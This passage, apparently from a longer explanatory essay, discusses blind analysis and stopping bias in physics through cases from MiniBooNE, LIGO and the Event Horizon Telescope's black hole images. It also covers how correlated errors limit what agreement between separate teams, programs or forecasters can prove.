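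The lenient rule lets stopping bias back in. Suppose physicists expect a value of 10, the true value is 12, and the analysis contains two bugs, one that adds 3 and one that subtracts 2. The blind result is 13. The team thinks this is too high, looks for something that could have raised it, and finds the first bug. The corrected result is 10, as expected, so the team stops looking. It has fixed a real bug and may have reported the change honestly, but its result is now 2 too low instead of 1 too high.

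Golub (2023), a physicist at North Carolina State University, argues in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* that blinding can lead a team to publish an analysis it knows to be wrong. His example is the gravity experiment at Irvine, which he knows from Klein and Roodman's review.

The Irvine physicists compared the pull of a 43-gram mass 5 cm from their balance with that of a pair of 7.3-kilogram masses 105 cm away. They chose the masses and distances so that moving the masses to opposite positions would barely change the twist on the balance if Newton's law was right. They learned the exact value of the small mass only after completing the analysis, and then published the result. They also improved the analysis and published the new version later.

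Klein and Roodman's account does not support Golub's conclusion that the first publication was "known to be wrong". They write of improvements, but a result can be improved without having been wrong. They do not mention any error that the group had found before publishing, or how far the result moved. Publishing both versions also let readers see what the group had changed after it knew the answer.

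Golub makes a good objection to the strict rule, but Klein and Roodman also reject that rule, in a passage that Golub quotes.

Golub makes a stronger argument about events that look unlike the expected signal. He argues that if a team can dismiss them after opening the box, its preconceptions still matter. He is right, so a team should write down beforehand what a signal ought to look like. Golub also points out that KTeV had to reveal its hidden sign early, but the hidden constant still kept its answer secret.

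Golub would rather rely on the character of physicists, since he sees little evidence that bias has distorted their results. He notes that the big jumps in Klein and Roodman's historical plots came with big gains in accuracy, which suggests that new techniques caused them. His reading of this weak evidence is reasonable, but good character does not protect against unconscious bias.

### MiniBooNE raises its energy threshold

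MiniBooNE's physicists tested a surprising result from an earlier experiment, LSND, which had found signs that one type of neutrino could turn into another over a short distance. If LSND was right, there might be a new kind of neutrino. The MiniBooNE team at Fermilab sent a beam of muon neutrinos towards a tank of 800 tons of mineral oil and looked for electron neutrinos.

*A Search for Electron Neutrino Appearance at the Δm² ~1 eV² Scale* (Aguilar-Arevalo, Bazarko and colleagues, 2007) describes how the team unblinded its data in stages. After the team had fixed its cuts, a program fitted the data between 300 and 3,000 MeV without revealing the result. The program then added the fitted signal to the predicted background, compared the sum with the data in several ways, and showed the physicists only how good each match was. Most of the matches were good, but for the energy visible in the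 detector, the chance of so poor a match was only 1%.

The program had already allowed for a signal of the expected kind, so such a signal could not explain the mismatch. The physicists next looked at the size of the discrepancy at each energy, without checking whether there were too many events or too few. The trouble seemed to be at the lowest energies, where some backgrounds are large and hard to model. They found no specific fault in their background estimate, but raising the threshold from 300 to 475 MeV would lose little sensitivity to the signal, so they raised it.

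The physicists may still have had some idea of the direction of the discrepancy. *The Search for ν_μ → ν_e Oscillations at MiniBooNE* (Tanaka, 2007) mentions that the sidebands had also shown signs of too many events at low energy. The team repeated all the stages with the new threshold, found no further problems, and opened the data.

| Neutrino energy | Events above the expected background | Significance |
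|---|---|---|
| 300–475 MeV (dropped from the fit) | 96 ± 26 | 3.7 sigma |
| 475–1,250 MeV (kept) | 22 ± 40 | 0.6 sigma |

If LSND's result were right, the range the team kept should have contained about 163 extra events. The team reported no sign of the effect and ruled out the simplest explanation of LSND's result at 98% confidence.

Under the strict rule, the team would have published a fit that did not describe its data. With the higher threshold, the data agreed well with background alone, but the fit left out the only part of the data that disagreed. Aguilar-Arevalo and colleagues reported this openly. They plotted the events below 475 MeV, gave the size of the excess and described how they had come to move the threshold. They also showed the limit from a second blind analysis, which used different software and kept the 300 MeV threshold. It reached a very similar conclusion about LSND.

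### An aeroplane over LIGO

In spring 2003, LIGO's physicists searched for short bursts of gravitational waves with three detectors, two at Hanford in Washington State and one at Livingston in Louisiana. The search covered about ten days of data, excluding the 10% they had used to tune it. The team's paper, *Upper limits on gravitational wave bursts in LIGO's second science run*, lists 16 moments when all three detectors registered something. Fifteen failed a test of whether the signals had matching shapes. One passed, although the team had expected only 0.05 to pass by chance.

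The physicists then checked the other instruments at the sites. Microphones at Hanford had picked up tens of seconds of loud noise, and the way its pitch changed from building to building matched a passing aeroplane. The team had already measured how the detectors responded to sound by deliberately making noise near them. The aeroplane was loud enough to explain the signals in both Hanford detectors. The signal at Livingston was much weaker and looked like an ordinary fluctuation.

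Nobody had planned a cut to exclude data affected by aeroplanes. Weinstein, a LIGO physicist at Caltech, recalls that private planes were not allowed over Hanford and that the pilot was lost. But according to the team's paper, the plane was on a typical approach to a nearby airport, and others had left similar traces in the data.

The physicists had to keep the event under the rules of the blind analysis, but they found it unacceptable to go on treating an aeroplane as a possible gravitational wave. Weinstein describes a long "religious war" between statistical purists and colleagues who thought it was too early in the detectors' life for strict blinding. Those colleagues included the people who had built the detectors.

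The team eventually removed the event by applying a general rule. It discarded every minute in which a Hanford microphone recorded strong noise between 62 and 100 Hz, and set the threshold far below the loudness of the aeroplane. The rule removed 0.7% of the data. It also removed the strongest false alarm from the background sample, which the team had made by shifting the Livingston data in time so that any match with Hanford had to be accidental.

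The physicists then made their limit slightly weaker to account for the late change, because a team that looks for an excuse whenever an event survives may eventually discard a real wave that arrived during a disturbance. They simulated searches with many such excuses available and found that they should calculate the limit at 92% confidence to be sure of 90%.

| Treatment of the event | Upper limit on strong bursts per day |
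|---|---|
| Keep it | about 0.44 |
| Remove it, with no allowance for the late change | about 0.25 |
| Remove it, with the allowance (published) | 0.26 |

The published paper gives only the last of these limits. The other two come from the standard tables for the team's statistical method. Ignoring background, the tables give an upper limit of 4.36 events if a search finds one and 2.44 if it finds none. Removing the aeroplane therefore made the limit about 40% stricter, and the allowance loosened it only slightly.

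Before the next run, the team made the detectors 100 to 1,000 times less sensitive to sound. It also made noise picked up by the microphones a regular reason to discard data, according to *Gravitational wave burst vetoes in the LIGO S2 and S3 data analyses*.

### Telling a correction from stopping bias

Readers can check whether there is evidence of a mistake apart from the unwelcome result, even though they cannot know what the team hoped to find. LIGO's case is strong because the microphones would have recorded the aeroplane whatever the analysis had found. MiniBooNE's case is weaker because its physicists had good reasons to distrust the results at the lowest energies but never found an error there.

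The reason the team started looking for a mistake also matters. MiniBooNE's team started because a planned test failed while the answer was still hidden, whereas LIGO's team started because of the result itself. LIGO's team had sensibly decided in advance to examine any event that survived, but it had no matching plan to search for missed waves if none did. When a search is one-sided like this, even sound corrections will tend to push the result in the same direction. LIGO made its allowance for this reason, and readers should be more suspicious of a team that makes a late correction without one.

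A correction should apply to all the data, not just the event that caused the trouble, and the paper should give enough detail for readers to undo it. Sometimes the team itself can't tell which version is right. When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave in 2015, the signal was so loud that it matched up with random noise in the time-shifted data and looked like background. Removing these false matches would mean changing the background estimate after seeing the result, but leaving them in would mean counting a real wave as noise. Weinstein knows of no correct answer and recommends calculating the background both ways to show the range.

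New data can help settle a question that an earlier correction left open. MiniBooNE kept running, and *Updated MiniBooNE Neutrino Oscillation Results with Increased Data and New Background Studies* (2020) reports 3,348 events between 200 and 1,250 MeV, where the team expected 2,710. The excess is 4.8 sigma, so the extra events were not just a fluctuation, and the team could not safely have left them out of its first paper.

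## How did the Event Horizon Telescope use four separate teams, and did their result hold?

Blind analysis is easiest when the answer is a number or a few events, because analysts can keep those hidden while they work. Astronomers at the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) wanted a picture of a black hole, and they had to look at the picture to make it. They guarded against their own expectations by having four teams make it separately.

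The EHT is a worldwide network of radio telescopes that observe the same object at the same time. In April 2017 they observed the giant black hole at the centre of M87, a galaxy about 55 million light years away. Theory predicts that light from the hot gas around a black hole forms a bright ring around a dark area called the shadow. For M87 the predicted ring was between 19 and 38 microarcseconds across, depending on the black hole's mass. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, by the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2024), compares the resolution needed to seeing an orange on the Moon.

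### Why the data do not fix one image

A pair of telescopes measures how strongly the source's brightness follows a pattern of parallel stripes, and where on the sky those stripes lie. It does not record a picture. The width of the stripes equals the wavelength divided by the distance between the telescopes, so telescopes farther apart measure finer detail. At the EHT's wavelength of 1.3 mm, telescopes nearly 11,000 km apart measure stripes 25 microarcseconds wide.

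In mathematical terms, each measurement gives the image's Fourier transform at one point:

V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy.

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at each position on the sky, while u and v give the separation of the two telescopes as seen from the source, measured in wavelengths. If astronomers knew V for every u and v, they could calculate the image exactly. But only seven of the EHT's telescopes could observe M87. Two stand close together in Chile and two in Hawaii, which leaves five sites and ten pairs for measuring fine detail. The Earth's rotation changes the separations during the night, so each pair measures V at a series of points, but large gaps remain.

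Because of the gaps, many images fit the same data. Adding a pattern made up only of stripes that no pair of telescopes measured changes how an image looks but not how well it fits. To choose between such images, astronomers have to assume something about the source, for example that all its light comes from a small area.

The atmosphere also shifts the stripes by unknown amounts. Astronomers can cancel much of this error by combining measurements from three telescopes. Suppose the air shifts the phases (the positions of the stripes) by a, b and c at the three telescopes. The three pairs of telescopes then measure their true phases plus a − b, b − c and c − a. These errors add up to zero, so they don't affect the sum of the three phases, called the closure phase. This loses some information, since seven telescopes give 21 phases but only 15 independent closure phases.

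### Two ways to fill the gaps

Radio astronomers have long used a method called CLEAN, which treats the source as a collection of bright points. CLEAN starts with a raw image, calculated as if every missing measurement were zero, where each point of light looks like a bright spot surrounded by false ripples. It finds the brightest spot, records a point there, subtracts that point and its ripples, and repeats this until little is left. It then blurs the recorded points to match the telescope's resolution.

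The analyst decides when to stop, how much weight to give each telescope, and where the program may place points. Between rounds, the analyst also uses the current image to correct the telescopes' calibration, so a mistake in an early image can change the data used to make the next one.

Regularized maximum likelihood (RML) works in the opposite direction. The program starts with a trial image, calculates what the telescopes would have measured, and adjusts the pixels to make this quantity as small as possible:

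J = (sum of α × misfit to the data) − (sum of β × score for a preferred property).

The preferred properties include smoothness, few bright pixels, and resemblance to a round blob of a given size. The analyst chooses these properties and the weights α and β. If the β weights are too large, the image looks the way the analyst prefers but no longer fits the data.

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019) warned in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* that, with so many choices involved in making an image, it is hard to know which features are real. It saw a particular danger of "collective confirmation bias" because the EHT had fewer sites than most such networks and there was no comparable earlier image of a black hole to check against.

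### Seven weeks without contact

The collaboration had practised before the 2017 observations with "imaging challenges". Participants received synthetic data and tried to reconstruct a picture they had not seen, and a website compared their attempts with the original. Doboszewski and Elder report that one of the hidden pictures was Frosty the Snowman, so a method that turned everything into a ring would have failed that challenge.

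For M87, the collaboration divided its imaging experts into four teams. Each team could process the data however it liked but could not discuss its results with the others. The teams also could not tell one another which telescopes seemed to have produced poor data, since a shared decision to distrust one telescope could have biased all four images in the same way. Teams 1 and 2 mainly used RML, and Teams 3 and 4 mainly used CLEAN. All four worked on an early version of the data from 11 April, which had the most stable calibration.

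After seven weeks, the teams submitted their images to the website. The collaboration first used blind measures of similarity to check that the images were consistent, and then compared them directly. All four images showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, brighter in the south. They differed in the ring's thickness, in how the brightness varied around it, and in the total brightness, which each team had to assume.

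| Team | Main method | Assumed brightness (janskys) | Misfit to closure phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RML | 0.94 | 2.06 |
| 2 | RML | 0.43 | 2.48 |
| 3 | CLEAN | 0.42 | 2.44 |
| 4 | CLEAN | 0.42 | 2.33 |

A misfit of 1 would mean that an image differed from the measurements by about as much as expected from random noise. The four images had similar misfits, so the data alone were not enough to determine the details on which they differed.

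The teams' assumptions about brightness also show how agreement can mislead. In its paper, the collaboration estimated the true brightness at 0.66 janskys, with a 95% range of 0.56 to 0.82. That estimate depends on strict assumptions about calibration, but if it is right, all four teams were wrong, three of them by nearly the same amount. The measured diameter of the ring barely depended on the brightness each team assumed.

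The collaboration calls this stage "blind imaging", but it was not a blind analysis in the sense used so far, because each team could see its own image throughout and could have kept adjusting it until it looked like a black hole. Separating the teams prevented them from copying one another but could not remove an expectation that they all had from the start.

### Replacing judgement with scripts

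The collaboration therefore added a second stage that depended less on expert judgement. It wrote scripts for DIFMAP, an imaging program that uses CLEAN, and for eht-imaging and SMILI, two that use RML. It ran each script with every combination of settings on a coarse grid, including settings it expected to work badly.

To score the settings, the collaboration created synthetic EHT data for four simple sources: an even ring, a crescent (a ring brighter on one side), a filled disc, and a pair of blobs 32 microarcseconds apart. The synthetic data had the same gaps as the real observations and included realistic telescope errors. The collaboration chose these sources because their signal strength varied with telescope separation in much the same way as M87's, so a program could not distinguish the ring from the disc or the blobs by that variation alone.

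Settings had to pass two tests, and few passed both. They had to produce images of M87 that fitted the real data on all four observing days, and to reproduce the synthetic sources, on average, at least as sharply as the telescope's nominal resolution.

| Program | Combinations tried | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | 1,008 | 30 | 3.0% |
| eht-imaging | 37,500 | 1,572 | 4.2% |
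| SMILI | 10,800 | 529 | 4.9% |

The collaboration made the first test easier for DIFMAP by allowing an extra 10% error on each measurement. It did this because DIFMAP's images tended to exceed the limit on misfit, partly because the script gave less weight to the most sensitive telescope.

The collaboration then used the best settings for each program to make an image for each of the four days. All twelve images showed the ring. The collaboration blurred the sharper RML images to match those from DIFMAP and averaged the three images for each day. The average for 11 April became the famous picture. Doboszewski and Elder think that, by blurring the images, the collaboration deliberately gave up detail that only some of the programs supported so that it could be more confident in what remained.

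The scores could have favoured settings that turn anything into one of the four test shapes. To check for this, the collaboration removed one shape at a time and chose the settings again using the other three. With the settings chosen without the disc, all three programs still produced a disc from the disc's data.

It also left out one site at a time. The ring still appeared without the data from Hawaii, but without the telescope in Mexico its brightest part moved to the opposite side. Without the site in Chile or the one in Spain, the programs could no longer reconstruct the ring well. An image made only from closure quantities, which do not depend on the calibration of individual telescopes, gave the same diameter and bright side as the main result.

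The ring's diameter was the most stable feature, at 40 ± 3 microarcseconds with DIFMAP and 41 ± 2 with the RML programs. The thickness differed more, largely because of DIFMAP's blurring. It was about 28 microarcseconds with DIFMAP and 16 with the others, and the collaboration concluded only that it was 20 or less. The collaboration also warned readers not to trust the bright knots along the ring.

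### What the teams had in common

All four teams used the same observations, so a fault in the data would have affected every image. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results and the Role of ALMA* (2019) mentions three independent calibration pipelines, but the imaging paper used the output of only one.

The teams also knew what to look for. Theorists had predicted a ring, and EHT observations in 2009 and 2012 had found a source about 40 microarcseconds across, without showing its shape. Doboszewski and Elder add that team members with similar training and careers may have made similar choices without talking to each other.

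One remedy would have been to give a team synthetic data without telling it that the data were synthetic. Doboszewski and Elder suggest that this might have wasted the astronomers' time, because experts could recognise signs of a ring in the strength of the signals before making any image. But the disc and the pair of blobs used in stage two imitated the main features of those signals, so synthetic data based on one of them could have shown whether a team that expected a ring would produce one where there was none. The earlier imaging challenges tested something similar, but the participants knew that they were being tested.

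Stage two was not independent of stage one either. DIFMAP needed a circular window to limit where it could place points, and the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration used the structure in the early images as a guide for setting it. The script tried window diameters from 40 to 100 microarcseconds, and all the accepted settings used 60 to 90. The RML programs also favored a small source, in their own ways. For example, eht-imaging started from a round blob, which was 40 or 50 microarcseconds wide in every accepted setting.

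The main light in all four synthetic sources also fell within about 70 microarcseconds. The tests therefore showed that the programs could recognise different shapes in a small area, but not how they would handle bright features outside it. The collaboration argued that such features would have made the signals vary in ways that no image confined to a small area could match.

### Was the ring an artefact?

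Because the collaboration released its data, outsiders could make their own images. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, reported finding no ring. They found a bright core with a second feature about 33 microarcseconds away and a third about 83 microarcseconds to the west. They also found a faint jet extending several thousand microarcseconds, similar to the one astronomers see at longer wavelengths.

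They argued that gaps in the EHT's coverage had produced the ring. No pair of telescopes had measured stripes about 40 microarcseconds wide, and in the raw image of a single point, the nearest false spot is about as far from the true one as the ring is wide. They thought the collaboration had mistaken this pattern for a real structure because it had looked at only a very small area. They also produced a ring from simulated data of a single point.

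The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) Collaboration replied in June 2022 with a short web page, *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*, which lists four outside analyses that had recovered the ring. The page attributes the new result to "a flawed understanding" of the data and methods but does not identify the flaw. The collaboration also maintains there that the ring appears with many different fields of view and that the EHT's data cannot reveal the large jet.

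In August 2022, Miyoshi, Kato and Makino disputed, in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"*, that the four analyses were independent. One group had used the collaboration's own software, another had used essentially the same method, and a third had assumed a ring from the start. The fourth analysis, by Carilli and Thyagarajan, had produced a ring when it started from a ring or a disc, but something else when it started from one point, two points or a broad blob.

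Some of these complaints are fair. Rerunning the collaboration's software shows that others can reproduce its image, but it would also reproduce any flaw in the software. The web page should have said where the supposed error was. But Carilli and Thyagarajan's result also counts against Miyoshi's image, because if this kind of imaging depends on where it starts, Miyoshi's group also made an assumption by starting from a single point.

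Stage two had already tested part of Miyoshi's alternative, in which the core and its nearest neighbour are about 33 microarcseconds apart. All three programs had drawn synthetic blobs 32 microarcseconds apart as two blobs, even with the EHT's real gaps in the data. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. VI* (2019) also compared simple shapes directly with the measurements, without making an image, and found that crescents fit the data better than pairs of blobs.

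The missing jet is weak evidence against the ring. When the collaboration added a large, faint jet to its synthetic sources, the accepted settings never recovered the jet but still reproduced the central shape. The third feature, 83 microarcseconds from the core, was harder to dismiss because it lay outside the area that the programs had searched. Miyoshi's group pointed out that the collaboration had not published simulations with bright features that far out. The group repeated its case in a follow-up, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024).

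### New observations and a wider field

The EHT observed M87 again in 2018 and 2021. *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87* (Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues, 2026) used those observations and the 2017 data. Thyagarajan had also worked on the 2022 analysis whose images depended on the starting point.

This time the group used a machine-learning program that needs no starting image. They had trained it on pictures unrelated to astronomy, so its training did not bias it towards images of black holes. It uses only closure quantities, which are unaffected by errors in calibrating individual telescopes. The group ran it on data from eight observing days, using fields of view 128, 225 and 450 microarcseconds across. The largest extends 225 microarcseconds from the centre, which is more than enough to include Miyoshi's third feature.

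On the best day of each year, the program produced a ring of the same size with all three fields of view. The average diameter over all eight days was 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds, in line with the collaboration's original figure of 42 ± 3. On days with poorer data, some images showed the ring less clearly. Miyoshi's group had used data from 5 April 2017 to show the effect of the field of view, and Lai and colleagues suspect that gaps or noise in that day's data caused the effect.

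This is the best answer so far to the claim that a small field of view created the ring. It does not test the reported jet, which would extend far beyond even the largest field. Lai and colleagues also fitted simple shapes to the closure data and obtained a diameter of 42.3 ± 1.1. They had built a ring into that model, so the fit supports the diameter but provides little evidence about whether there is a ring.

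The later observations make it unlikely that a chance fluctuation or a temporary fault produced the ring in 2017. They are weaker evidence against an artefact of the telescope network, because many of the same sites took part and might have left similar gaps in coverage. The ring stayed the same size between 2017 and 2018, but its bright side moved. Physicists would expect both, because the black hole's mass sets the ring's size and the gas around it is turbulent.

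Mass measurements made without the EHT provide a partial check on its result. Lai and colleagues calculate a mass of 6.5 ± 0.5 billion Suns from their ring diameter. Earlier studies had found 6.6 ± 0.4 billion from the motion of stars near the centre of M87 and about 3.5 billion from the motion of gas. The agreement with the stellar measurement is encouraging, but the lower mass would have produced a ring only about 23 microarcseconds across, which the EHT could hardly have resolved. Any clear ring it saw was therefore likely to match the higher mass.

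Finer details have not held up as well. *The Photon Ring in M87* (2022) reported a thin ring formed by light that had travelled part way around the black hole before escaping. Doboszewski and Elder describe the claim as contested, because critics found that the imaging method can produce such a ring when none is there.

### The Milky Way's black hole

The collaboration used separate teams again for Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. It is about a thousand times less massive than M87's, so the gas around it can change within minutes, while the EHT needs hours to collect enough measurements for an image. Gas between the stars also blurs the view.

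Five teams worked independently on images of Sagittarius A* in the second half of 2019, a few months after the M87 picture had appeared on front pages. They had even more reason to expect a ring than the M87 teams, and they knew what size it should be because astronomers had already calculated the black hole's mass from the orbits of nearby stars. That mass implied a shadow about 50 microarcseconds across.

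The teams' images still differed. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results III* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2022) reports that all the teams found a feature about 50 microarcseconds across, and many of their images showed a ring. But some teams also obtained images without a ring that fitted the data reasonably well, and the bright parts of the rings were in different places.

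The collaboration used these disagreements to design its next tests. It made synthetic data from seven simple sources that changed over time: three rings, two discs, a single point and a pair of points. The single point and the pair imitated the images without a ring that teams had found. The collaboration also added a fourth program, THEMIS, which produces a range of images consistent with the data and estimates how probable each one is.

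The accepted images fell into four groups. Three showed a ring, with the bright spots in different places in each group, and a small fourth group showed no ring. For 7 April 2017, the day with the best data, images without a ring made up at most 5% of the accepted DIFMAP, eht-imaging and SMILI images. The collaboration cautions that this share is not the probability that there is no ring, because it depends on which settings the collaboration chose to try.

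The collaboration ran the same procedure on a detailed simulation of a black hole with a ring to find out what a minority of images without one might mean. Up to 5% of the three programs' images again had no ring, so a few such images are expected even if the ring is real. The data from 6 April gave weaker support for a ring. Using those data alone, THEMIS produced mostly damaged rings or no ring at all, though it found clear rings when it combined the two days.

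The collaboration concluded that the evidence for a ring was "compelling". The published picture is an average, and *Synthetic gravitational lens image of the Sagittarius A\* black hole* (2026) questions whether averaging is appropriate and whether the collaboration chose the best settings. The objection matters most for the bright spots, because their positions differ between the groups and an average can show a combination that appears in none of the individual images. The diameter is less affected, because it was about the same in all the ring images on both days.

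### What philosophers make of the agreement

Philosophers and historians have followed this work closely, and *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023) describes their exchanges with the imaging group during the work on both black holes. Doboszewski and Elder belong to the same Harvard research centre as many EHT scientists, so they know the project well but are not complete outsiders.

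One defense of the M87 image is that different methods gave the same result from the same data, and that those methods gave other results when the data changed. Both findings are needed, because programs that drew a ring from any data would also agree with one another.

Galina Weinstein, a historian of science and not the LIGO physicist mentioned earlier, had objected in 2020 that agreement between the programs proves little. She argued that at most one way of making the image can be correct, and that a fourth program might show no shadow. If the fourth were correct, we would learn nothing from the other three agreeing. She was applying the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument about scientific models that contradict one another.

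Doboszewski and Elder reply that an imaging program is more like an instrument than a model. It contains no description of what M87 looks like, and the same program can reconstruct a disc, a ring or a snowman. Several programs can therefore all be reliable, just as several thermometers can. They also consider it highly implausible that the same numerical error affected CLEAN and RML, which have little in common.

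Their reply answers Weinstein's version of the objection, but Miyoshi's doesn't depend on a shared software error. If the gaps between the telescopes created the ring, they could have done so in two unrelated programs. The synthetic data are better evidence here than the agreement between programs, because they had the same gaps and still produced images of a disc or a pair of blobs when that was the source.

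Doboszewski and Elder also acknowledge that ATLAS and CMS provide a stronger check, since they have separate detectors as well as separate analysts. The EHT has no counterpart that could observe M87 in the same detail. They expect that the EHT may use fewer independent teams once astronomers trust its imaging methods. Sagittarius A\* is a reason to be careful about that, because the methods had already succeeded on M87 when the five teams began. A single team might have found a ring of the expected size and never learned that other images also fitted the data.

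## How much does agreement between separate teams prove?

The Event Horizon Telescope's four imaging teams all found a ring, but they shared data, training and expectations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four unrelated observations would be. The more correlated their errors are, meaning the more the teams tend to be wrong in the same direction, the less their agreement proves.

### The effective number of teams

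Suppose n teams measure the same quantity, each with a typical error σ, and the errors of any two teams have correlation r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated. If r is 1, all the teams make the same error. When the teams average their results, the square of the average's typical error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With unrelated errors it would be σ²/n. The n teams are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of unrelated teams:

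effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Four teams with a correlation of 0.5 count as 4/2.5, or 1.6.

| Correlation | Two teams | Four teams | Ten teams | Any number of teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | at most 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | at most 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.10 | at most 1.11 |

Adding teams reduces error only up to a limit, because each team's error has a part that all the teams share and a part of its own. Averaging the teams' results cancels much of their individual errors but none of the shared error. If all the error is shared, the average of a thousand teams' results is no more accurate than one team's result.

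Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how dependence among experts limits the precision and value of their combined opinions. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, call it surprising that an extra expert whose errors are correlated with the others' usually adds very little. Similarly, according to *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025), averaging more forecasts from professional economic forecasters improves accuracy, but the gains shrink quickly.

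Correlated errors also make teams agree more closely. The typical gap between two teams' results is σ × √(2(1 − r)), where σ is each team's typical error and r is the correlation between their errors. If each team is typically wrong by 10 units, two teams with unrelated errors typically differ by about 14 units, but two teams with a correlation of 0.9 differ by about 4.5. Close agreement can therefore mean that the teams are accurate or share an error. To tell which, researchers need to know the right answer or have some other good estimate of each team's error.

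### Programs that failed together

Software engineers can measure shared errors directly, because they can run a program a million times and check every answer. Some safety-critical systems use several versions of the same program, written by separate teams, and compare their outputs. The Airbus A310, for example, had two such programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. Engineers who calculated the reliability of these systems generally assumed that the versions would fail independently.

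*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the outputs with those of another program, which had already gone through several million tests.

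Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, these rates would have produced about 126 tests in which two or more programs failed, but there were 1,255. Three or more programs failed together in 704 tests, when fewer than one such test would be expected if the failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

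About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. One task was to check whether three points lay on a straight line. A program could do this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but sometimes fails because computers round numbers. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

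The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that writing several versions may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, which is where the dispute matters most.

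### Why people who never talk make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written in complete isolation can still fail on the same inputs, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

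average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the probability that two separately written programs both fail on the same input is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. If the programs failed independently, the probability would be only the squared average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

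Suppose that no programmer's code fails on 99% of inputs, and that 10% of programmers' code fails on each of the remaining 1%. A program then fails on average once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail once in a million inputs. But they both fail on 1% of the remaining 1%, or once in 10,000 inputs, which is a hundred times as often, even though neither programmer has influenced the other.

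Eckhardt and Lee calculated how a mixture of easy and hard inputs would affect a system that follows the majority of its programs. In one example, each program fails on average in 2 of every 10,000 cases, and the engineers want the whole system to fail less than once in a billion. They would need five programs if failures were independent, but 17 with a plausible mixture.

Using more programs can even make a wrong result more likely. If 60% of programmers get a certain input wrong, a single program has a 60% chance of failing on it. With three programs, the chance that the majority fails rises to 65%, and it keeps rising as more programs are added.

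Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation number could describe this dependence. The number of effective teams is a useful rough guide, but the correlation may be low on the easy parts of an analysis and high on the part that determines the result. Four teams of astronomers could be nearly independent in how they remove obviously bad data and still make the same mistake about a gap in the telescope network's coverage.

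### Would the teams do better if they talked?

Keeping teams separate can stop one team's mistake from spreading to the others, but it does not remove errors that come from the problem itself. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this trade-off with computer models, beginning with *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

In his models, a group of scientists must find out which of two methods works better. In each round, the scientists each try the method that currently looks better to them, see the results of the colleagues they are linked to, and update their beliefs. The methods' chances of success differ by only 0.1 percentage points, and each scientist runs 1,000 trials per round. Chance alone moves the success rate in 1,000 trials by about 1.6 points, so early results can easily favour the worse method.

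When everyone saw everyone else's results, the groups settled on a method quickly but were more likely to choose the worse one. A run of bad luck with the better method could lead the whole group to drop it, and then nobody would collect the data needed to correct the mistake. When each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, the groups were slower to settle but chose the better method more often, because some members usually kept testing it for longer.

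Zollman gave a medical example in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In 1954, a large study failed to find bacteria in people's stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it about three decades later, and they were right. But Zollman also found that a group can have too much diversity. If its members are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may not agree within a reasonable time.

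Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings. Limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, few trials and almost no difference between the methods. Otherwise, well-connected groups were about as reliable as less connected ones, and faster. Frey and Šešelja (2020), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed several of Zollman's assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on the assumptions used.

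Zollman's models also differ from a large collaboration because his scientists lose information when they stop collecting data on one of the methods. Teams that analyse a fixed set of observations cannot lose data this way, although they may abandon a good method of analysis after hearing of a colleague's strange result. The best argument for separating them is that temporary separation has few drawbacks. The Event Horizon Telescope's teams worked apart for seven weeks and then compared everything.

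### What separate analysts disagree about

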